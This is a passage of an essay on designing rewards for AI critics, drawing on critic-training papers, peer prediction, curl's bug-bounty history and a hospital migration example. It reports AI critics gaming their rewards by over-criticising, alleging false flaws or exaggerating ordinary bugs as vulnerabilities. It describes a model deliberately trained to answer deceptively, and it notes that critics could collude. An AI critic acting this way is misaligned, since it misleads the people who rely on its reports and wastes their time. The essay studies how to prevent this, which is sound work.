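Under the rewards in the table's first two columns of figures, the critic became too cautious. It rarely spoiled a correct answer but didn't get much better at fixing wrong ones. Under the last reward it became too aggressive, because spoiling a correct answer lowers the reward by only 0.2 while fixing a wrong one raises it by 1. If a critique is as likely to spoil a right answer as to fix a wrong one, criticising raises the expected reward whenever the chance that the answer is wrong exceeds one in six.

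Under all three rewards, the critic got better at recognising either right answers or wrong ones, but worse at recognising the other. Xi and colleagues solved this by first rewarding the critic only for correctly judging whether an answer was right. They then added a reward for a correct revision while still rewarding correct judgements. *RefCritic* (2025) combines the same two rewards and reports better critiques. DeepSeek's meta-verifier addressed a related problem by checking whether the flaws named in a critique existed.

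Plans have no answer key, so someone has to judge whether the revised plan is better. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) rewards critiques according to preferences between revised answers, which makes the method usable for open-ended tasks such as summaries. But the reward then depends again on a judge that can be fooled. If a critic alleges a false flaw, the planner may add a precaution, and the longer plan may look safer even though the change only wastes staff time.

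The critic can also get credit for finding the lost orders when the planner might have found them itself if asked to look again. To measure what the critique added, the hospital could have the planner revise one copy of the plan using the critique and another after simply being asked to check it. Someone who doesn't know which copy is which could then compare them.

### Waiting for the outcome

A plan's outcome is harder to dispute than any judge's opinion, but it is a poor basis for paying critics. Even if claim A is true, harm occurs only if the hospital has to roll back, which it expects one time in ten. A critic paid only when harm occurred would usually get nothing for a correct claim.

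The critic would also be paid only if the hospital ignored the warning, since a repaired or cancelled plan never produces the failure. Outcomes are more useful for scoring many small predictions over a long period. For example, Trębacz and colleagues track how often reviewed code needs a further bug fix, and have seen fewer such cases.

### Making critics pay when the planner refutes them

The planner has the most information about the plan and a strong incentive to refute false claims, so the hospital could use it to help determine which claims are true. Critics might leave a deposit with each claim and lose it if the planner shows the claim to be false. In an August 2025 message to a curl mailing list, Daniel Stenberg considered requiring deposits as a last resort if ending cash rewards didn't stop the flood of bad reports.

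Suppose the reward is $200 and the deposit is $20. If the judge upholds 10% of spurious claims and the planner successfully refutes the rest, a critic can expect

$$0.1 \times \$200 - 0.9 \times \$20 = \$2$$

from each spurious claim. A deposit of $23 would turn this into a small loss. A true claim that the judge upholds 90% of the time would still earn about $178.

The planner benefits from refuting true claims as well as false ones, so the critic should lose its deposit only if the judge can check the rebuttal, for instance by finding the export step the critic said was missing. If the claim remains unresolved, the critic should get its deposit back. Otherwise critics would stop reporting flaws that are hard to demonstrate, and people who can't afford deposits would stop reporting altogether.

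### Agreement with other critics

*Peer prediction* pays people for answers that help to predict other people's answers, so nobody has to know the truth. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. A separate model, which they call the expert, estimates how likely participant $t$ is to give a certain answer, $A_t$. It then reads participant $s$'s answer, $A_s$, and estimates again. Participant $s$ earns

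$$\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t)$$

Suppose the expert thinks there is a 20% chance that a second critic will report misread liquid doses, and raises this to 60% after reading the first critic's report. If the second critic does report them, the first earns $\log 3 \approx 1.1$. If the first critic's report had instead lowered the estimate to 10%, the first critic would have lost about 0.7.

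Qiu and colleagues show that honest answers are an equilibrium under certain assumptions, so no participant can expect to gain by being the only one to lie. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it with peer prediction. This restored most of its lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Asking a 7-billion-parameter judge to rate the answers worked less well. The researchers used the questions' known answers only to measure the results.

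The guarantee doesn't cover participants who collude, and Qiu and colleagues leave that problem largely open. Critics built on the same model could cause similar trouble without colluding, because they share mistakes, and one critic's mistake earns points when it helps predict another's.

A simple rule that rewards agreement would also give nothing to a critic that notices something the others miss. Qiu and colleagues argue that their version can be fairer, because someone who understands a tricky question can often explain where others will go wrong. But a critic that reports claim B in one sentence gives the expert no such explanation. The hospital could use peer prediction to compare critics over hundreds of claims, but it shouldn't reject a single claim just because no other critic made it.

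### What happened when curl stopped paying

The curl project stopped paying for vulnerability reports on 1 February 2026, saying it wanted to remove the incentive to submit made-up ones. In August 2025, Stenberg had suspected that ending the payments wouldn't change much.

At first it seemed to work. On 12 February, Stenberg reported in his weekly email, *Daniel's week*, that submissions had fallen, although some worthless AI-written ones were still arriving. But curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne, a platform that runs such reward programmes, to GitHub. Stenberg's blog post later that month, *curl security moves again* (2026), suggests that the move might explain part of the drop.

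curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without cash. If money had been the only reason for the flood, the number of reports should have stayed low. Instead, reports were arriving about twice as often by April as in 2025, and *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) puts the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at or slightly above its level before the flood of AI-written reports. By October, according to Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, AI had played some part in every one of the hundreds that curl had received in recent months. He saw no end to the flood in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026).

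Ending the payments may have discouraged some dishonest reporters, but better AI tools arrived at about the same time. Stenberg told Elektroniktidningen that he mainly credits the tools, because many other projects saw the same improvement and HackerOne had changed almost nothing that could explain it. The episode shows that people will send many reports even when the project doesn't pay them. They may want a reputation or be testing a product.

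Critics can also exaggerate when no money is at stake. Anthropic's scanning service got no reward from curl for its 45 reports in November, but Stenberg still thought it far too ready to call ordinary bugs vulnerabilities. Mahmud's models rejected 325 correct designs and missed only 59 buggy ones, with no reward for either answer. Three of the models became 11 to 16 percentage points more accurate when they had to trace the logic step by step and give their reasons before their verdict, mostly because they rejected fewer correct designs.

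Money can still attract good critics. In July 2024 Google raised its top rewards for vulnerabilities by up to 200%. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) found that Google then received more high-value bugs. Some came from experienced researchers who turned to more valuable targets, and some from a few very productive newcomers. The total rose by about 13 bugs a month, or 37%, but the evidence that the higher rewards caused this overall rise isn't conclusive.

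Wang and colleagues' main data end in 2024, before AI tools became common, so the tools can't explain much of the change. But they counted only distinct bugs that Google's engineers had confirmed as vulnerabilities. Most reports lead to no such bug, and the main results don't show whether higher rewards also brought in more spurious ones. Google could pay well partly because it had engineers to check everything, whereas curl's small team had to spend its own time on each bad report.

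### Reputation instead of money

A reputation score makes a critic's future income or access depend on its past accuracy. HackerOne gives reporters a score called Signal. GitHub has warned that reports in categories it has excluded may lower the sender's Signal and reputation, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. Some programmes also require a minimum score or limit how many reports a newcomer can send. *Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification* (2020) cites earlier research in which HackerOne had some success with both measures.

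Such scores could also keep good critics from leaving. Help Net Security quotes Shubham Shah, an experienced security researcher who no longer wants to report to programmes that can't distinguish known researchers from people with no credibility. Stenberg also expects that curl will need to consider how reporters have behaved in other projects.

But a judge who knows a critic's reputation may give its claims too much credit. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) analyses 9,942 reports across 316 reward programmes. Nearly identical reports sometimes received different verdicts, and reporters with higher reputations did slightly better. If a good reputation makes a claim more likely to succeed, and each success improves the reputation, then reputation gradually stops measuring accuracy. The hospital can use a critic's record to decide which claims to check first, and then hide the critic's name from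 the judge.

Critics can also escape a bad reputation by opening a new account, or build a good reputation with easy claims and then use it to push a false claim. The hospital should keep a separate record for each version of an AI critic, because an update can make the old record misleading. It should also separate records by type of claim, because a critic that is excellent at finding faults in scripts may be unreliable about night shifts.

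### Paying for claims A, B and C

For claim A, the hospital can pay the critic when a neutral tester reproduces the lost order. The test takes about four hours, so the hospital could ask the critic for a deposit that covers the tester's time. It should pay a small amount for showing the defect exists and a larger amount if the defect matters to the plan. If it paid the full amount for any defect, it would get many reports of defects that don't matter to the plan, like the reports of ordinary bugs in curl. Paying only for defects that matter would give the critic a reason not to mention the paper log.

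The reward for Claim B shouldn't punish a reasonable false alarm. The critic should state the probability that the claim is true, and the hospital should check the claim whatever the judge thinks of the argument, because a check takes so little effort compared with the possible loss. If the doses turn out to be correct, a critic that said 10% should lose very little reward. The hospital can also test critics in advance by taking the conversion program from an old migration, changing the units, and seeing which critics notice.

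None of these designs works well for claim C, that night staff will bypass the double-check. Nobody can plant a future habit in a plan, an auditor can only offer another opinion, and the ward managers might agree with one another because they have all heard the same stories. The hospital can pay for the part that someone can check now, such as which nights the rota has only one qualified nurse. But if it pays for nothing else, its critics will report plenty of rota problems and stop warning it about tired staff. It could also pay a flat fee for a fixed number of forecasts, whatever the judge decides, and renew the contract only if the critic's earlier forecasts have proved accurate.
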